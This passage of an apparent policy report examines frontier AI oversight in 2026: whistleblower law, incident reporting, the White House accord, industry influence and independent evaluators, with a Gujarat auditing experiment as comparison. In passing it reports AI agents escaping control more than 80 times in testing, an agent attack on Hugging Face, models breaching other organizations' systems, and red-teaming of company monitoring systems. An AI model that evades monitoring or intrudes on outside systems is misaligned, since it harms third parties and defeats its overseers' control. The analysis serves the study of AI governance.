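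A warning might achieve nothing even if the law protects the employee who gives it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and Koch's own organization ran the survey. The attorney general's office has since been adding AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

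### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would bar companies from punishing employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase but also requires that the danger result from a catastrophic risk, which the federal bill does not. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

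The engineer's position would improve considerably. In every row of the table, the engineer reports to a federal agency. In every row except the last, the engineer also expects the model to attack the grid.

| The engineer's situation | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by the federal proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Manages this risk and expects more than 50 deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Manages this risk and expects 20 deaths, with damage below $1 billion | No | Probably |
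| Works on an unrelated product and expects more than 50 deaths | Probably not | Yes |
| Tests models as a contractor and expects more than 50 deaths | Probably not | Yes, in the defense-bill version |
| Manages this risk and expects a wrong forecast to cause the blackout | No | Probably |

The engineer would still need to reasonably believe that a particular danger exists. A general feeling that AI is moving too fast would not be "specific", and a short local power cut might not be "substantial".

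Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Until Congress acts, most private employees who report a danger that breaks no law must rely on state law, which usually protects only reports of violations.

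### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers developers that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model they offer in Europe, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined and must show compliance in other ways. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

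If the blackout the engineer feared happened, the developer would have to tell the EU's AI Office within two days. California would allow 15 days unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It might not require a report at all if the blackout hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. The EU code also asks for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report on its causes within 60 days after that. Cruise, by contrast, still didn't mention in its second crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

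European protection covers a wider range of warnings. Companies that sign the code promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks learned through work for the company, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise has no threshold of 50 deaths, and its wording seems to include contractors. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has backed the promise for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's online reporting tool but could rely only on the company's promise.

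The code also goes further than SB 53 on incentives, because it calls on companies to keep their risk staff independent and give them an incentive to estimate risk correctly. This comes close to directly requesting honest risk assessment, although outsiders would find compliance hard to check.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. By mid-October, according to Euronews, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

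Those cases may depend on how the AI Act defines a general-purpose model. Kodama and Chen note that the definition excludes a model while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI could argue that the act's duties did not apply to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Enforcement in California so far

SB 53 has led to accusations but no publicly known fine. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so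 for its latest models. If the group is right, the attorney general could easily prove the violation, because the promise is public and anyone can check whether the assessments were published.

Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant to the case, because unfair-competition law can cover practices that break other statutes. But these older laws don't require 50 victims, which may be why the state relied on them.

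Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put rapid development ahead of safety. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents, because a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone is hurt or the deception clause applies. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had made a transparent effort to understand the problem, had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem every major developer has encountered. No court has ruled on the claims.

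### When people report candidly

A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to tell the state only what it must. Other industries have had this problem for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compared reporting in nine of them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It found that reporting systems can aim to help an industry learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible for harm, but few do both. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes frankly to someone who may fine them.

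Aviation handles this by separating the two aims. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, but a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the FAA. NASA staff remove details that would identify the reporter, and the FAA generally can't use the report to punish anyone unless it involves an accident or a crime. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that it has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

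Near misses are valuable because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that collected only reports of serious harm would provide few cases to learn from.

Confidentiality alone doesn't make people take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry from the start. Pilots also have strong unions, which helped to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

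AI resembles rail more than aviation in this respect. Its developers compete fiercely, share little about their models and employ few union members. A pilot's report about a confusing runway sign costs the airline almost nothing, but an AI engineer's report about an escaped agent could delay a major release. Aviation's reporting system also did not reveal what Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS before the 737 MAX crashes. Near-miss reporting seems to work best for errors that cost companies little to disclose.

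Legal duties to report can work when more is at stake. Wei and Heim cite research on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. This evidence is more persuasive than the aviation totals because it concerns harm, not just the number of reports.

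SB 53 requires developers to report the worst events but has no comparable channel for near misses. A confidential channel run by an agency without enforcement powers might have brought one of OpenAI's early alarms to outside experts before the attack on Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services could run it, since only the attorney general can seek fines. But SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to other state agencies, so staff would need a firmer guarantee of confidentiality before they trusted the channel.

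### Vague promises and defensive reporting

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A promise of "appropriate" testing, for example, is much harder to break than a promise to have outsiders test every model for attacks on power systems. Vague wording also weakens the employee protections, because staff outside the safety team are protected only when they report violations. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

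Companies also exploit vague definitions. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, unsure which documents about defects they had to give NHTSA, answered in confusing language and denied that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles for those same problems. Some states' data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. SB 53's test of whether a deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves a company at least as much room for argument.

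Reporting duties can lead a company to write less down. According to research cited by Wei and Heim, firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Investigators reconstructed what Boeing and Cruise knew largely from internal messages, and a cautious lawyer at an AI company could conclude from those cases that engineers should put less in writing. A duty to disclose may even discourage a company from testing for a danger.

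SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Companies that redact a published document must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. Even under these rules, a company's statements can be accurate but too general to be useful.

Making the rules more specific seems better than dropping the duty to report. When states closed the loophole for encrypted data, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. California must review each year which models and developers SB 53 covers, but the law doesn't require it to review what counts as an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

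## The White House accord and political pressure on AI oversight

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but the federal government has so far relied on a voluntary promise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models got into other organizations' systems during testing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump prefers the term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order he signed the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with it.

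### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed for the AI developers, and Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it.

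| Layer | What each company promises | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking | Which capabilities are too dangerous, and what to do about them |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How large and how independent the team is |
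| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Whom to hire and what they may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and ensure that problems get fixed | What counts as fixed |

None of the layers has a deadline. The auditors report to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish their findings or send them to a regulator. The accord sets no penalty for breaking the promise. It also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies (Duball, *White House, major AI developers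 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The accord is weaker than an earlier voluntary agreement in one respect, because it includes no promise to report publicly on what AI systems can and cannot do. Seven companies made that promise in July 2023, as part of the non-binding commitments to the Biden administration listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. They included Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the 2026 accord. The new accord is, however, more specific about who should check the controls.

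The third layer also has a gap. In the wording that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes, the outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm this without asking whether the controls are good enough. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's monitoring tool caught its agents but staff let the test continue, and an auditor who checked only that the tool worked would have found nothing wrong.

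### The case for self-regulation and the reply

Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. A detailed statute might become outdated just as quickly, whereas the companies can update a voluntary standard at the regular meetings they agreed to hold.

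The argument from speed is reasonable and has some support outside the administration. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. The argument from complexity is weaker, because outsiders who struggle to understand a model also struggle to check what its developer tells them about it. The accord depends on an outside evaluator being able to do useful work inside these companies, and a government agency could hire the same people or give them legal powers.

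Critics object mainly that the companies still decide how closely anyone checks them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that companies control both the scope and the scale of oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that "the only way" to reduce AI's harms was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. His claim is too strong, given the record of aviation's voluntary reporting system, although airlines have less to lose from candor than AI companies would.

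Some signers did not consider the accord sufficient either. Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei said the same, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball writes that, according to company emails the newspaper had seen, executives wanted to speed up testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This report is better evidence of production pressure than OpenAI's own technical account. The accord's board committee might help in a case like this, because it gives staff who check the controls a way to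 reach directors without going through executives. It would help less if the directors were as eager for the release as the executives.

### Why a government might not want bad news

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. No single US agency both promotes and regulates AI, but the administration as a whole has several reasons to prefer reassuring assessments of AI's risks.

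One political pressure is competition with China. The AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025 treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name the White House's fear of losing its lead over China as one reason a coordinated slowdown would be difficult. An official who believes the country is in a race will see a warning about a model partly as a threat to the schedule. The federal health-technology office cited Trump's order on American leadership in AI to help justify its proposal to abolish the labels that told hospitals how developers had tested their AI, which would leave hospitals with less information about risk.

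The administration also wants investment. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump backed more data centers alongside the accord. That week OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to more than $2 trillion. An official finding that the leading models were unsafe could put some of that money at risk. But Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a much starker warning than anything in the accord. Companies have a legal reason to include bad news in a prospectus, because they can face lawsuits if they leave out known risks. They also tend to include every conceivable risk, which makes each warning less informative.

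A government that uses AI may also want to avoid being embarrassed by its own systems. On the morning of the signing, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered website for finding federal services. Officials who promote such a service have less reason to publicize its failures. Medicare, for example, did not publicize its demands to the suppliers of its treatment-approval AI. Those demands concerned problems such as late decisions, so Medicare's silence is weak evidence of how an agency would handle a catastrophic risk.

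In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Because Clayton is responsible for intelligence and Bessent for the economy, the group will probably hear a lot about China and growth. But intelligence agencies also know how to assess threats, and Clayton could use that expertise to assess the models themselves.

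Politicians also need campaign money. Federal filings show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in the second half of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump. Leading the Future, a committee that Brockman backs and that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. On the other side of the debate, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

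### Influence or shared interests?

These donations do not show that anyone bought a policy. The Brockmans' gift cannot explain Trump's order on American leadership in AI, which he signed months earlier, in January 2025. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. In September 2026, Musk joined Amodei and Sam Altman in calling for slower AI development. Huamani and Chan list pushback from Trump among the obstacles to that plan, which suggests that even the largest donors don't always get what they publicly ask for.

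A specific request followed by a matching decision is better evidence of influence. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws, arguing that those laws could benefit China. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The timing is consistent with influence, and OpenAI and the administration shared an argument as well as a goal. But Trump had promised to deregulate AI during his 2024 campaign, and he might have issued the same order without OpenAI's proposal. Meeting records, or drafts that reused a company's wording, would be stronger evidence.

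The industry has also lost some of these fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry had supported. In September 2026 the administration wanted less federal oversight than several leading developers were publicly requesting. If officials chose self-regulation for their own reasons, the result is not regulatory capture. However, companies may publicly request rules they don't expect to get.

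### What research on industry influence has found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who brought up agenda-setting more often than any other route of industry influence. Thirteen described advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten described influence over academic research. Seven mentioned the deference that policymakers give to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media. The experts mainly feared that industry would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. Interviews like these are good for identifying routes of influence for researchers to investigate, but they can't establish which route matters most. Experts may mention lobbying often simply because it is easier to see than deference.

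US agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before issuing a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to find every source the comments cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. If companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, we would expect their comments to contain a lot of it.

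A comment of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and nearly ten if it came from a university. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave that work to them. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. 38 organizations, about a third of them civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

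Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems right, with some reservations. They excluded reports attached to comments as supplements, which a company could use to flood an agency with material. Their business category covers every company that commented, not just AI developers. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and those descriptions may be more useful to a regulator than a reference to someone else's paper, or more misleading.

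They also suggest that the shortage of citations conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They suspect these calls may be a tactic to delay regulation, but citation counts can't show motive.

The study did not test whether comments changed any rules, and the earlier research it reviews is divided on this. Some studies found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Another examined 854 federal rules and found that agencies had not changed the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Companies can also lobby in private, testify before Congress and talk to reporters, none of which a study of public comments captures.

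Research on funding looks at an earlier stage, before there is any evidence to submit. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that more than half of the computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the financial ties are, but not whether they changed anyone's findings. Companies may fund researchers who are good, or who already work on questions that interest the company. Detecting an effect would require comparing funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, or following researchers before and after they took the money. Even that would miss the studies that nobody proposed because no funder would have wanted them.

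### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Boeing needs a certificate for a new airliner. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits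 on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this industry.

The evaluators inside companies would address the problem that the accord leaves to each board. They could see test results and talk to engineers before a release, without depending on what executives chose to pass on. They would still need protection from political pressure, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business and a regulator there would answer to an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed.

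Duball reports that Trump has continued to oppose new federal legislation, and he is its most important opponent. Johnson described agreement in Congress as "elusive", and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. The companies are not united against regulation. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was already backing the FRONTIER Act in September.

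### Do safety rules serve the leading companies?

That support makes some people suspicious. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier developers, and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant strict rules that shut out newcomers, which is Stigler's original sense of the term.

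Some evidence supports the charge. A company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can meet a testing requirement more cheaply than a start-up can. Rubio-Licht writes that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. If the leading developers designed the tests, they could choose ones that their own models passed easily. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 also invites suspicion, though the company may simply have learned something from the Hugging Face attack.

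Other facts don't fit the charge well. SB 53's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which exempts most newcomers. Amodei's plan would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would slow the leaders most, since a company further behind has no such model to hold back. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that industry influence would weaken regulation rather than make it too strict. No federal law of this kind is in force yet, so nobody can measure its effect on competition.

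A company's gain from a rule is a poor reason to reject it. Large airlines can absorb the cost of aircraft inspections more easily than small ones, but the inspections still benefit passengers. More useful questions are whether a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would face the same duty, and who writes the tests. On the second question, the accord deserves at least as much suspicion as the bills. Its six signers agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. Congress could then adopt rules that the largest companies had written for themselves.

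## An experiment with auditors in Gujarat, and who pays AI evaluators

Under the White House accord, each AI company chooses the outsider who checks its safety controls. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors from 1996, when the state's High Court began requiring audits. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how half of a group of factories got their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

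### A market for favorable reports

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report, and it could close a plant, or cut off its water and electricity, if the plant submitted no audit.

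Plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little can't have been taking all the samples. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

### Changing the auditors' terms

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

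- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks.

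To set the bonus, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the recheck for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the rechecks, which measures how widely they varied. They averaged the results for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged those two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

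Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old system. That system's auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, with 73% just below it, at 75–100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had been controlling their emissions just enough to comply, the rechecks would also have found most of them just below the limit.

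Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, but some false reporting continued. They reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for fine particles, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator enforced the limits. It ordered or threatened a shutdown in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

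The fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

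### The same auditors under both systems

The more honest firms might have been more willing to join the new system, which would make it look more effective than it was. The researchers could check this because some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms. Its staff, skills and total income were the same under both systems, so they can't explain the difference.

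The Gujarat experiment is unusually direct evidence that incentives distort risk assessments, because the assessors stayed the same and only their terms changed. When Feynman compared engineers' and managers' estimates of the shuttle's risk, the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in what they stood to gain. A narrower comparison of each firm's readings against the rechecks in Gujarat points the same way, but it uses far fewer readings and is not statistically conclusive.

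The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some parts to fail on their own. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor paid from the central fund. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work.

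Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the auditors' bonus began. The bonus may have caused this, but it started for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else that changed then could also explain the jump. The results therefore support changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors all together, but don't show that changing who pays would be enough.

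### Who evaluates frontier AI in 2026

AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains, according to a paper led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2026). The outside evaluations that do occur are done on very different terms.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
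| METR | The company, with METR's agreement | Donors, though companies provide free use of their models | Varies; has included unreleased models and internal monitoring systems | Varies; a company may review it first |
| UK AI Security Institute | The company and the government, by agreement | UK taxpayers | Varies by agreement | The government, within its agreement with the company |
| US government center | The company and the government, by agreement | US taxpayers | Models before and after release, sometimes without their safeguards | The government, within its agreement with the company |
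| Commercial assessor | Usually the company | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The company | The company | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The auditor writes it; the company redacts it |

METR is the clearest case of an evaluator that refuses the industry's money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it does not take donations from employees of frontier developers. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and it needs their permission to study anything unreleased. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said that METR did not claim to have audited anyone or to provide meaningful oversight, and that companies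 had made no formal commitments to give it access.

Since then, that access has sometimes been quite deep. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies. METR published the OpenAI results on October 22, three weeks after the company had dismissed a researcher who said he lost his job over his communications with METR. OpenAI evidently did not block publication, though the testing may have happened before the dismissals.

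Companies have more influence over the reports than over METR's income. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary, *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR worked on that 2025 evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its own risk assessment with METR, and how both organizations revised their documents during the process. Such exchanges can correct mistakes or soften conclusions, and a reader of the final version can't easily tell which happened.

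A company can also limit an evaluator by narrowing the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR stressed that its review of the Hugging Face attack would be brief and not a full search for the root cause. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information. METR wants outside investigators to have much broader access, including permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

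Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they have depended on its cooperation. Britain set up its institute in 2023 without any legal power to demand access to a model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models can do without them. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The program is voluntary, however. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

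This center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a different conflict of interest. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could expose the center to the administration's preference for good news about American AI, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

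Outsiders also can't see what standard the government applies. On August 3, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose its measures or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

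Among AI evaluators, commercial assessors are most like the auditors under Gujarat's old system. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many are small and could come to depend on the companies whose products they test. Some of their staff may still own shares in a former employer, or hope to work for a company they are evaluating. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

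For now, American developers can refuse any of these evaluations, or stop cooperating when their agreements allow it. The main legal exception is the European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

### Proposals to change who chooses and pays

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

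However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Under the old system in Gujarat, the regulator did receive the auditor's complete report, but that did not make auditors report honestly.

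The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of room to decide when to use them.

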